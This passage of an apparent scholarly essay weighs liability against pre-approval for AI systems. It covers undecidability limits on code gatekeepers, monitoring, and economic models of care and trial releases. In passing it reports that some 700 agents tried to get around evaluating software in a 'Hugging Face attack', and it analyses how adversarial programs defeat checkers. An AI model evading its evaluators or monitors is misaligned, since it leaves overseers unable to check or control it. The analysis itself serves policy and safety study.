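Pérez-Acle, of the Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, studied what is possible despite these theorems. He imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Every decision must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, someone can show that a program deletes the records by stating how many steps it takes to do so, because anyone can then run it for that many steps and check.

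He considers three requirements and asks whether such evidence exists for every program that violates them, and for every program that complies.

| Requirement | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
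| Any of these, judged only up to a time limit | Yes | Yes |

A gatekeeper that sees a program delete records it was forbidden to delete has proof of a violation, just as seeing a program halt proves that it halts. But watching a thousand steps without a violation doesn't prove that the next step will be safe, and for some safe programs this kind of observation is the only evidence available.

Secrecy is harder to check because the gatekeeper must compare two runs of the program, each with a different secret. If the published reports contain different words in the same place, the program has leaked something. But if one report is just shorter than the other, an observer cannot tell whether the secret cut it off or the program is still writing it. With a duty to answer, both compliance and violation are hard to establish, because a program that has answered every request so far may ignore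 the next, and one that has not answered yet may still do so. The law usually avoids the problem of late answers by setting a deadline.

Pérez-Acle also finds that evidence can confirm that a program meets a requirement only if a finite record of its visible behavior is enough to settle the question, whatever the program does later. He therefore advises rule-writers to require a visible act where they can, such as publishing a signed statement before taking an action. For example, a rule that made developers check their agents' isolation before a test could also make them publish a signed record of the check. The record would prove that the check took place, but not that the agents would then behave well.

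### How much a reliable rulebook misses

A rulebook is sound if it never permits an unsafe program. Any sound rulebook fails to permit some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it. If it finds any, it does the forbidden thing; otherwise, it keeps searching. If the rulebook permitted this program, the program would be unsafe and the rulebook unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never permits it, so the search never ends and the program is safe.

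This omitted program consists of the rulebook's checking procedure and a short wrapper. If the rulebook is n bits long, the program is n + c bits long, where c does not depend on the rulebook. Making the rulebook longer therefore cannot eliminate the omissions. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper was under 950 characters each time.

A regulator need not worry much about refusing this particular program, because its only use is to make a point about rulebooks. But the rulebook also omits infinitely many other safe programs, and some of those may be useful. In practice, the cruder a gatekeeper's checks, the more safe programs it rejects. In one experiment, Pérez-Acle exhaustively examined very small machines with three to five internal states. The crudest safe list, which admits only machines without any forbidden operation, covered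 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. In another experiment, he ran 483,641 programs of one to four instructions, and more refined methods correctly classified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe.

### Time limits and finite machines

The proofs assume that a program may run forever. If the gatekeeper only needs to know whether a program will do something forbidden within an hour, it can run the program for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed environment where the program can do no damage. This test gives a definite answer for every program.

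Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also save time on every program by reading its code. His counterexample is a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted: it does the forbidden thing if the verdict is "safe" and arrives with enough time left, and it does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe." A checker that is always right must spend at least a fixed fraction of the hour on this program, and that fraction does not shrink as the time limit grows. The checker can therefore be faster than running the program in the sandbox by at most a constant factor.

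Real computers have finite memories, which also makes the question decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it runs for that many steps without doing anything forbidden, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it will repeat itself. But a memory of only 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters, has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case, and at least about as much memory as the machines it checks.

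Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that, in practice, checking a computer exhaustively takes a much bigger computer, checking that one takes a still bigger one, and so on. A proof that some method would work after 2^300 steps is no more useful to a regulator than a proof that no method exists.

### Adversarial and typical programs

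These theorems concern the worst case, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises among random programs. He generated 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions and ran each for a limited number of steps. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the entire sample, and a 128-step test missed none.

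One error persisted however long the test of secrecy ran. The test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. In every case he traced, the program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one report always looked shorter than the other.

Pérez-Acle got the opposite result for programs designed to defeat a checker. He tested eight checkers, each against a counterexample built for it, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time. He concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

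This is encouraging for pre-approval, but Pérez-Acle adds that the simulations do not estimate how deployed agents behave. An AI system does not write instructions at random, and some agents have tried hard to get around the software that evaluates them, as about 700 did in the attack on Hugging Face. None of them is known to have written a program that refers to its own checker in the way the proofs require, but a regulator cannot assume that the code agents submit is as harmless as a random sample. The simulations also used a forbidden operation that software can recognize at once, whereas software would have much more trouble recognizing bad medical advice. Pérez-Acle says the operation is a specified event and not a model of harm.

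### Lists that a gatekeeper can use

A gatekeeper does not need to judge every program correctly. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs that it must admit, O, from all those that it may admit, P. It can do its job if it has a checkable list, A, that lies between them:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The list must contain every program in O, the programs the gatekeeper has to approve, and nothing outside P, the safe programs. It may leave out other safe programs, which the gatekeeper can then refuse. If a law required the gatekeeper to admit every safe program, O and P would be the same, and no checkable list would exist for a rule such as "never delete the records." Legislators therefore partly control how hard the task is when they decide which applicants have a right to approval.

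Programmers already use such lists. eBPF lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system, but only if a verifier can prove each one safe, so some harmless programs are rejected. With proof-carrying code, the programmer must supply a proof of safety and the recipient only checks it, so the burden is on the programmer, as it is on an applicant for a license. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum limits the computation that each transaction may use.

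Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from a few components and operations proved to have a desired property, and combining them in ways that preserve it. Engineers can construct infinitely many systems with the property this way, even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has it.

An ordinary neural network is suited to advance checking in one respect, because it performs a fixed amount of computation on each input and always halts. But checking every possible input would be infeasible, since an input of L bits can take 2^L forms. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that tests each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. The final output always passes the test, though it may be less useful. The hard part is writing the test. A program can easily check that an output lies between 0 and 1, but there is no agreed formula for whether a piece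 of advice is harmless.

The guarantee can also fail when a developer turns a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. The filter approves each output separately, but a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would force the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. This would make it possible in principle to determine whether the system is safe, but the system could still be unsafe.

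### Systems that change

Gumbau Mezquita disputes how much this achieves. He accepts that an algorithm can, in principle, check a single finite machine, but he proves that no algorithm can do so for all finite machines at once. He thinks a general AI would need that broader guarantee because it might rewrite itself into almost any finite machine. He also shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. In his view, a certificate can remain valid only for a system that has stopped changing its behavior. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would be just as hard to verify.

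Gumbau Mezquita's result, like Turing's, is about a procedure that works for every system. A developer could avoid the difficulty by allowing a system to change only in provably safe ways, although Gumbau Mezquita would count this as giving up some generality. The practical consequence for licensing is modest. An authority could approve a specific version of a system and require a new application after any substantial change.

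Gumbau Mezquita further argues that no method of certifying advanced AI can be at once infallible, fast enough to use and complete, meaning that it certifies every safe system. A regulator would naturally give up completeness and refuse some safe systems, while a developer in a hurry might prefer to give up infallibility.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, use the halting problem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every AI system, whether it will always keep the goal that people gave it. They conclude that somebody has to check the system while it is working, especially before it takes an irreversible action. They also calculate how far apart the checks may be. Suppose each step of a task is correct with probability at least p, provided that the earlier ones were. Then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this at or above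 a target τ, the longest permissible stretch between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, a check is due after at most 13 steps, so a 100-step task needs eight checks. If each check corrects an existing error 99% of the time, the risk that an error survives any of them is at most 3.83%. Without checks, the calculation guarantees only a 0.6% chance that all 100 steps will be correct. These figures are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure p for its own system. A law requiring such checks would be an advance rule based on a predicted error rate instead of a proof.

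### How far Rice's theorem reaches

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects to applying Rice's theorem to every question about an AI. Building on the work of Alfonseca and colleagues, he developed a formal theory of machine traits, such as being intelligent, contained or moral. He found that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait. Deciding whether a machine is contained or moral is therefore not necessarily impossible, and anyone who claims it is has to prove it for the trait in question. Fox thinks it may well be possible to prove that people will be able to turn certain systems off.

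His objection weakens broad claims that AI safety is undecidable, but it does not affect the proof that reduces the halting problem to deciding whether a program will commit a specified forbidden act. That proof constructs the troublesome program directly, so it does not need Rice's theorem.

### From the theorem to the law

Pérez-Acle's results seem to favor liability over pre-approval. To certify that a program will never do something forbidden, an authority may need evidence that does not exist. A court only has to establish that the program did it once, and a finite record can show that. Perhaps the law should therefore wait for violations instead of trying to confirm compliance in advance.

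Yet the same asymmetry is at least as good an argument for monitoring. Software that can detect a forbidden operation can also block it before it takes effect, and a regulator can require such a monitor without predicting whether it will ever be needed. This works only for acts that software can detect in time. A monitor can stop an agent from deleting a database but may not flag plausible investment advice that later ruins a customer. A court has an advantage there because it can examine what happened to the customer. But it has that advantage because harm is hard to define in advance, which would be true even if the halting problem were solvable.

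The theorem applies to the developer as much as to the regulator. It holds even for Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, which can read all the code and take as long as it likes. Developers' knowledge of their own systems therefore does not help here, although it usually exceeds the regulator's and is a common reason for leaving safety decisions to developers. Greater intelligence would not help either, if Fox is right that no physical system can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. A developer that faces liability therefore has no perfect method for predicting whether a release will lead to a lawsuit, and must rely on partial checks like those available to a regulator. Whether the threat of damages still makes such a developer careful is an economic question.

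A court can avoid the halting problem only because the program has already run, so it can examine what the program did instead of predicting what it will do, as a regulator must. By then, the court can compensate the victim but not prevent the injury. If a plaintiff asks a court to take a system off the market before it hurts anyone, the judge faces the same prediction problem as a regulator.

A regulator may refuse any AI system whose safety it cannot verify. Undecidability means that a reliable regulator will reject some safe systems, but it does not force the regulator to approve dangerous ones. The proofs do not show how many useful systems would be lost, and whether licensing is worthwhile depends heavily on that number.

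The reduction also works for software of any kind, not just AI. If it ruled out approval in advance, it would do so for train-scheduling software too, yet Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as a field where engineers successfully use formal verification. The engineers can do this because they restrict the programs and inputs they have to consider. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the hardest problems, but many AI products have narrower purposes.

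The proofs rule out one kind of law, which would require an authority to approve every safe system and reject every unsafe one, whatever developers submitted. That is not enough to support the argument from unpredictability, whose second premise is about advance rules in general. An authority does not need a perfect checker if it may refuse doubtful cases, tolerate a small rate of error or require monitoring.

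## The economic comparison of liability and regulation

Whether a law can tolerate a small rate of error depends on how much harm the errors do and how much preventing them would cost. Economists compare liability with regulation, their usual word for advance rules, by asking which makes the sum of these two costs smaller.

### Care and expected harm

Suppose a company spends x on care, such as testing or a safer design. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident would do harm h. The total cost that society can expect is

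x + p(x)h

The aim is to make this sum as small as possible, which usually means accepting some accidents. A company should keep spending until one more dollar of care prevents only one more dollar of expected harm. *Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023) gives the example of a developer who could spend an extra hour reviewing code. If the review lowers the chance of a $20,000 mistake by one percentage point, it is worth $200, so the developer should do it only if the hour costs less than that.

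A company that pays nothing for harm to other people has little reason to consider that harm when deciding how much care to take. Under strict liability it pays for both the care and the harm, so the amount of care that is cheapest for the company is also cheapest for society, and a court only has to measure the harm. Negligence can lead to the same amount of care, but the court then has to know how much care was appropriate and how much the company took. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) therefore groups negligence with regulation among the methods that perform badly when the state has poor information. Premise 3, that liability works without a prediction, thus fits strict liability much better than negligence, the more common kind of liability.

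The two kinds of liability also differ in how much activity they allow. In another of Sarel's examples, a developer can launch one algorithm that would earn $2,500, or also launch a second that would earn $1,000. Each needs $100 of precautions and would still do $2,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only for the precautions, so it launches both. Under strict liability, it launches only the first, because the second would cost it $2,100. The example illustrates Weil's point about the decision to build a system at all.

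### Shavell's four determinants

Strict liability works this well only if the company knows the risk, expects a lawsuit and can pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better:

- **Knowledge.** If companies know more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it, they should choose their own precautions and pay for the results. A poorly informed regulator will set standards that are too strict or too lax.
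- **Ability to pay.** A company with $1 million has no more reason to prevent a $100 million accident than a $1 million one, because it would lose everything either way.
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may not sue if each of them lost only a little, if the harm took years to appear, or if nobody can tell who caused it.
- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator also has to supervise companies that would never have hurt anyone.

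Knowledge and administrative cost usually favor liability. Regulation becomes more attractive when companies cannot pay or are unlikely to face a lawsuit.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell suggested that existing law roughly follows this pattern. The law relies mainly on liability for accidents such as when a man chops down a tree in his backyard and it hits his neighbor's garage. He knew more about the danger than any official could, he can probably pay, and everyone knows who did it. The law regulates dams, explosives, drugs and carcinogens much more heavily, because the harm may exceed the company's assets or be hard to trace. Shavell added that the fit is only approximate, since interest groups also influence the law. AI has features of both groups, because a developer knows its product better than officials do, but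 the worst harm could be more like the collapse of a dam.

### The formal model

The companion paper also contains a mathematical model of the choice. Companies differ in how much harm an accident would do. Each knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across companies, so it has to set one standard of care, s, for all of them. It chooses the standard that minimizes

s + p(s)E(h)

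where E(h) is the average harm. This standard is right for an average company, too strict for a safe one and too lax for a dangerous one.

Under liability, each company can adjust its care to its own h. But victims sue only with probability q, and the company can pay no more than its assets, y. It therefore minimizes

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. Unless a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full, it takes too little care.

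In the model, regulation goes wrong because the regulator lacks information, and liability goes wrong because lawsuits and payment are uncertain. Either error can be larger. In Shavell's numerical example, the harm an accident would cause is spread evenly across companies from $10,000 to $100,000, and a company that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−0.1x). Ideally, a company at the bottom of that range would spend about $69 on care and one at the top about $92. The best single standard is $86.12. Liability alone does better than this standard if companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard does better if they have $60,000 and a 50% chance, because liability then leads no company to spend more than about $80. Shavell also shows that using both instruments is often better than using either alone.

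The economist Martin Weitzman had made a related comparison in 1974, between limiting pollution and taxing it. He found that neither has a natural advantage, because an authority that lacks information can set the tax wrongly as easily as the limit. Shavell replied that liability differs from a tax because the authority has to set a tax before it knows how much damage the pollution will do, while a court sets damages after the harm has happened. This argument is a more exact version of premise 3, but it concerns only what the state has to know, and the model assumes that every company already knows how much harm it could do.

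### An example with two developers

A simple example shows what happens without that assumption. Two AI developers can each spend $10 million on care, which lowers the developer's chance of an accident from 10% to 4%. An accident would do $100 million of harm if developer A caused it and $500 million if developer B did. Care therefore prevents $6 million of expected harm at A, which is less than it costs, and $30 million at B. Ideally only B would take care, for a net gain of $20 million.

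A regulator that cannot tell the developers apart has to apply the same rule to both. If the rule requires care, society gains $20 million from B's care and loses $4 million on A's, for a net gain of $16 million.

Under full liability, meaning strict liability where a lawsuit is certain and the developer pays in full, each developer decides for itself whether to take care. A does not take care and B does, so the gain is $20 million. But if B faces a lawsuit with probability q, care saves it only $30 million × q. When q is below one third, this is less than the $10 million that care costs, so B stops taking care and the gain falls to zero.

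Now suppose neither developer knows which type it is. Each thinks it is equally likely to be A or B, so it expects an accident to do $300 million of harm. Care would prevent $18 million of expected harm, and under full liability both developers take care. The gain is $16 million, the same as under the rule. Liability loses its informational advantage because the developers no longer know anything the regulator does not.

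Because the developers don't know their types, liability also depends more on lawsuits. Care now saves each developer only $18 million × q, where q is the chance of a lawsuit, so both stop taking care if q falls below 5/9 (about 56%). At a 50% chance of a lawsuit, B takes no care, though it would if it knew its type.

| Law | What each developer knows | Who takes care | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
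| Uniform rule | Its type or only the average | A and B | $16 million |
| Full liability | Its type | B | $20 million |
| Liability, q below 1/3 | Its type | Neither | 0 |
| Full liability | Only the average | A and B | $16 million |
| Liability, q below 5/9 | Only the average | Neither | 0 |

Shavell's formulas lead to the same conclusion for any number of companies. Companies that know only the average harm will all choose the same level of care, just as they would under a uniform standard. If they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay, that level will be below the standard a regulator with the same knowledge would set. When developers know no more about a risk than the regulator does, liability can therefore match a well-chosen rule, but it can do better only if it is cheaper to run or if developers know something else that matters, such as their own costs.

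This conclusion assumes that the regulator's estimate of the average is right. A regulator that thought both developers were like A would impose no rule, and society would lose the whole $16 million. Under liability, each developer makes its own estimate, so if one makes a mistake, the other may not. But developers can be wrong in the same direction. If both believed that an accident would cause only $100 million of harm, neither would take care under liability, and a better-informed regulator could recover the $16 million with a rule.

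Shavell extends his model to cover such mistakes by letting part of the harm depend on something that only the regulator knows. If companies greatly underestimate that part, regulation is better. If they greatly overestimate it, the prospect of damages already makes them careful enough, so a rule adds nothing.

### What AI developers know

Sarel applied the four determinants to ChatGPT in 2023. He concluded that knowledge and administrative cost favored liability, as did ability to pay if developers had enough money. He found that only the chance of a lawsuit favored regulation, unless the law could make lawsuits easier. But any one determinant can outweigh the other three, so a majority in favor of liability does not settle the question. In the two-developer example, B's knowledge of its own risk is useless once q falls below one third. Sarel's main example was also fairly mild. A lawyer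 copies ChatGPT's wrong answer about stolen goods into a court brief, and his client suffers.

Sarel argues that AI changes too fast for regulators' knowledge to keep up. Developers probably know best which precautions they could take and how much it would cost to build them into their code. They still have much of this knowledge even when AI behavior is unpredictable. For example, a company can know what it would cost to isolate its agents from one another without knowing what the agents would do if it didn't isolate them.

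Liability can keep some of its advantage because developers know what care costs them. Suppose both developers still expect $300 million of harm, but care costs one $10 million and the other $20 million. Care would prevent $18 million of each developer's expected harm, so under full liability the first developer takes care, for an expected gain of $8 million, and the second does not. A rule requiring both to take care would gain only $6 million, because the second developer would spend $2 million more than its care was worth. Unpredictability therefore weakens the argument for liability based on developers' knowledge but does not eliminate it.

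Weil argues that liability gives companies a reason to address risks that regulators did not anticipate, whereas regulation gives them little reason to do more than the rules require. This advantage depends on the company having noticed the risk.

Some legal scholars go further and hold that the opacity and unpredictability of AI make existing liability law inadequate. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes this on economic grounds and argues that these scholars exaggerate how disruptive AI is. The two-developer example partly supports him, since full liability still gains $16 million when neither developer knows its type, though it no longer does better than the rule.

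### Risks that nobody has identified

The ignorant developers in the example still know that an accident is possible and what would make it less likely, but a developer may also face risks it has never thought of. Some economists argue that liability for such risks cannot make anyone more careful, because nobody can weigh the cost of a precaution against an unknown danger. Sarel points out that some precautions work against many dangers. Better security software keeps hackers out whatever they were planning to do, so a developer that fears liability has a reason to install it without knowing the specific threat. An advance rule can require the same software for the same reason.

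Liability for unknown risks can also discourage companies from offering a product at all. Faure, Visscher and Weber (2016), in *Liability for Unknown Risks*, give the example of a swine flu vaccine, which manufacturers agreed to sell only after the US federal government promised to be the sole defendant in any lawsuit. When a company cannot estimate what it might owe, strict liability can keep useful products off the market, as critics often say pre-approval does.

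Looking for unknown risks may reveal them, and the kind of liability affects whether developers want to look. Suppose care costs each of the two developers $20 million. Neither knows its type, so each expects care to prevent $18 million of harm and reasonably decides against it. If B discovered its type, it would learn that care prevents $30 million of harm. Under strict liability, this discovery is worth $10 million to B, because B can then spend $20 million to avoid $30 million in expected damages.

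Under a negligence standard that considers only what a developer actually knew, the discovery would cost B $20 million. Before the discovery, a court would have found B's conduct reasonable and B would have paid nothing, but once B knows, it has to take care. Sarel warns that a developer might therefore avoid using a bug-detection tool. Courts can remove this problem by asking what the developer should have known.

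Faure and colleagues also consider whether a regulator should do the research instead. A regulator could study a risk once and share its findings with every company, which is cheaper than having each company repeat the work. But companies know their own products better and are often the first to notice a problem. Faure and colleagues find strong arguments for regulating unknown risks, provided that liability accompanies regulation. A regulator's research supports the case for regulation only if it can uncover what companies do not know, which is impossible for some risks.

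### Payment and lawsuits

Sarel gives no general answer on ability to pay, because the answer depends on how rich the developer is and how far the harm spreads. Unpredictability tends to make it harder for developers to pay in full, because it widens the range of possible harm and a developer cannot pay for the worst of it. A developer with $300 million could pay in full for an accident certain to cause $300 million of harm. If the harm is equally likely to be $100 million or $500 million, the average harm is the same, but the developer would pay either $100 million or its full $300 million, an average of only $200 million. Empirical studies cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found strong evidence in environmental law of the problem of developers being unable to pay in full.

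Lawsuits against AI developers face several obstacles. Sarel notes that misinformation from a chatbot may harm many people slightly, so none of them has enough reason to sue. The system may also have changed by the time a case reaches court, so the victim would have to reconstruct how an earlier version behaved. Even when the harm is concentrated, as with the lawyer's client, it is unclear whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. OpenAI's terms of use in June 2023 denied liability to users and required them to cover third parties' claims against the company.

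Unpredictability adds to these difficulties because it is harder to prove a developer was at fault if nobody knew the system could behave as it did. Shavell also shows that when courts don't hold companies liable for harm that seemed too unlikely to foresee, companies expect to pay less than the average harm they cause, so they take too little care. Unpredictability therefore makes regulation more attractive on this point, especially where victims have to prove negligence.

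The size of the effect varies with the kind of harm. The Hugging Face attack had an obvious victim and a known source, whereas a scattered harm, such as slightly worse advice to millions of users, might never lead to a lawsuit.

Legislators and courts can partly correct for missing lawsuits. Sarel examined European proposals that would require developers of high-risk systems to keep records and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a developer's fault caused the harm. The record-keeping duty is an advance rule that makes liability work better.

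Another remedy is to increase the damages. Shavell explains that if victims can make an injurer pay only with probability q, damages of h/q, where h is the harm, restore the right incentive. If q were 25%, a court would order developer B to pay $2 billion for a $500 million accident, and on average B would pay for all the harm it caused. But the court would need a reasonably accurate estimate of q, and B would need to have $2 billion.

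### The cost of running each system

Sarel expects regulation of AI to be particularly expensive. Developers can move their servers to another country to avoid strict rules, and each government has a reason to leave the work of regulating to others. Companies that are already careful also have to pay to prove it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes the existing advance regulation of the most advanced models in the United States as "anemic," so officials there would have to build much of the system from scratch.

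An advantage of liability is that nobody has to bring a case until harm occurs. Shavell describes an extreme case in which the threat of liability makes everyone careful, care prevents all accidents, and there are no lawsuits. But when accidents do happen, AI cases may be unusually expensive because the records can be too long for people to read, as they were after the Hugging Face attack. Unpredictability also raises the cost of regulation, since each new model needs its own tests. Liability is likely to remain cheaper if serious accidents are rare, but if they are common, supervising the few companies that build the most advanced models could cost less than litigating every accident.

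Injurers' ignorance does allow courts to save money on measuring harm. The parties to a lawsuit spend a lot on proving exactly how much harm occurred. Shavell argues that this precision improves incentives mainly when injurers know beforehand how much harm they might do. Drivers usually do not know how badly they would injure a pedestrian, so they would drive about as carefully if courts awarded rough averages. Similarly, the two developers that do not know their type would behave the same way if a court charged $300 million for every accident instead of the actual harm, as long as care affects only the chance of an accident and not its size.

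This weakens the claim that courts have an advantage because they can see what happened. The exact size of the harm affects a developer's care only if the developer could have anticipated it. The exact size still matters a great deal to victims, because a flat award of $300 million would leave B's victims $200 million short.

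## When developers know no more than regulators

In the two-developer example, full liability did as well as a rule when neither the developers nor the regulator could tell which developer was more dangerous. That result depended on everyone having the same estimate of the average harm. People who know equally little about a risk may still estimate it very differently, because they have little evidence that would bring their estimates closer. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites research in which experts and forecasters estimated extreme risks from AI, and the estimate at the 75th percentile was about 100 times the one at the 25th.

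Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask which kind of law works best when nobody knows how much harm a system will do and the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. They conclude that a regulator should require testing on a limited group of users and then decide whether to approve a wider release. Liability alone fails in their model, even though the developer pays for all the harm its system does to others.

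### Two estimates of the same danger

Suppose that releasing a system is worth $10 million but may cause $1 billion in harm. Society puts the chance of harm at 2%, so it expects $20 million in harm and a net loss of $10 million. The developer puts the chance at 0.5% and expects only $5 million in harm. If the developer earns the full value of the release and has to pay for all the harm, it expects to gain $5 million and releases the system.

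Full liability makes the developer count all the harm it expects, including harm to other people. But if society's estimate is right, the developer expects too little harm. Release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 1%, and the developer's estimate is below that threshold while society's is above it.

A court could increase the damages, as Shavell proposed for injurers who often escape a lawsuit. Damages above 2,000 would deter this developer. But the court would need to know what the developer believed, because a developer that put the chance of harm at 0.1% would go ahead unless damages exceeded 10,000. Damages that high would also stop a system that everyone agrees has a 0.2% chance of causing the harm, even though its expected harm of 2 is well below its value of 10.

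The example also bears on Weil's argument that liability suits a society that disagrees about AI's risks, because what developers pay depends on the harm that actually occurs. The payments are right on average, but the developer decides whether to release before it pays anything. Even if society is right about the 2%, there is a 98% chance that no harm occurs, and the developer may then take that as proof that it was right. Lawsuits can quickly correct a developer's optimism about harm that happens every week, but may not correct its optimism about a rare disaster until the disaster has happened.

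### The model

Guerreiro and colleagues generalize this situation to N households, one developer and two periods, the short run and the long run. Each user gains u from the system, net of any harm the user expects to suffer personally, and the developer charges u. Each user also adds to a harm that falls on every household, such as fraud or political polarization. Society expects one more user to do h_s of harm to each household, while the developer expects a smaller amount, h_d. The developer suffers χ times as much harm as a household, where χ is 0 or 1.

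In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or beta test it with a limited group. A trial with μ users produces evidence about the harm with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which evidence is certain. Because α is between 0 and 1, the first users add the most to this probability. The evidence reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. In the second period, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

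Without regulation, the developer releases the system to everyone at once if

χ · h_d ≤ u

whereas immediate full release is best for society only if

(N + χ) · h_s ≤ u

The two limits can differ greatly. With a million households, a gain of $50 per user and χ = 1, society should accept an expected harm to each household of at most about 0.005 cents per user, but the developer would accept up to $50. If χ = 0, the developer would release the system however dangerous it was.

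When the expected harm is above society's limit, the best policy is a trial, not a ban. Society expects to lose something on the trial itself, but the evidence lets it release a good system later and withdraw a bad one. (If trials had fixed costs, which the basic model leaves out, some systems would not be worth testing at all.) The best number of trial users is

μ = κ · (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

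where Λ compares the gain that society expects from an informed release later with the loss it expects from each trial user now. An unregulated developer has a higher Λ than society, because it ignores all the harm to others and underestimates the harm to itself, so it tests on too many people.

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider users who overlook harm to themselves, such as weaker memory from relying on AI. The developer can charge these users more than the system is worth to them. This widens the gap between the developer's decisions and what is best for society, but it does not change which policy is best.

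### Charging for actual harm

The model includes an ideal form of liability. The developer always pays a charge equal to the harm that the system actually does to households, and nobody spends money on lawsuits.

If the developer and society have the same beliefs, this charge leads to the best outcome. The developer now bears all the costs and benefits, so it chooses the right number of trial users and makes the right decision about release. Liability can therefore still work when the developer knows no more than the regulator, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to investigate before a full release.

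Optimism does. The developer's expected gain then exceeds society's by

(N + χ)(h_s − h_d)

for each user. In the numerical example, the corresponding difference is 15, which is the gap between 2% and 0.5% multiplied by the harm of 1,000. It is enough to turn society's expected loss of 10 into an expected gain of 5 for the developer.

### Taxes set in advance

A regulator could instead tax the release according to the harm it expects. In the example, a tax of 20 would deter the developer whatever it believed about the danger, so the tax avoids the main problem with liability.

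An optimistic developer expects good results from a trial, so it values the trial more than society does and wants to include too many people. To correct this, the regulator has to charge optimistic developers a higher tax. But it cannot observe developers' beliefs, and a developer that knew optimists paid more would pretend to be pessimistic. With a fixed tax per user, the regulator can at best choose a rate that is right on average, which leaves some developers testing on too many people and others on too few.

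This error may be small. If α = ½, the best number of trial users is proportional to the square of Λ, as long as that number is below κ. Suppose society thinks a system has a 98% chance of passing the trial and the developer thinks 99.5%. A developer that paid a tax equal to society's expected harm would include only about 3% too many users. If society thought the chance was 50% and the developer thought it was 95%, the same tax would lead to a trial 3.6 times the best size.

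Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a tax that would work perfectly. It takes all the developer's revenue, or more, unless the developer chooses exactly the number of users the regulator wants, so in practice it is a limit on users.

### Required testing followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a policy that sets such a limit directly. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise, it caps the number of users in the first period and uses the results to decide whether to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

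The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that every developer is at least as optimistic as society, so each one wants at least as many users as the cap allows and chooses exactly that number.

The running example shows how much a trial can help. Suppose full release is worth 10 per period, with a possible harm of 1,000 per period. A trial on 1% of users has 1% of both the value and the possible harm. Suppose also that either a trial or a full release reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system leaves the market in the second period.

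| Choice in the first period | Society's expected gain over both periods | Developer's expected gain under full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone | −0.2 | 14.95 |
| Trial on 1% of users | 9.7 | 10 |

Society expects to lose 0.1 during the trial, because the benefits are 0.1 and the expected harm is 0.2. After the trial, it has a 98% chance of a safe release worth 10. The developer also thinks a trial is better than nothing but prefers full release, so the regulator has to require the trial.

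In this case, a liable developer would withdraw a dangerous system without a regulator's order, because the trial has settled the question. Approval matters when the results are less clear. Suppose mildly reassuring evidence from the trial lowers society's estimate from 2% to 1.2% and the developer's from 0.5% to about 0.3%. Society would still expect a loss of 2 from full release and the developer a gain of 7, so they would still disagree about whether to release the system.

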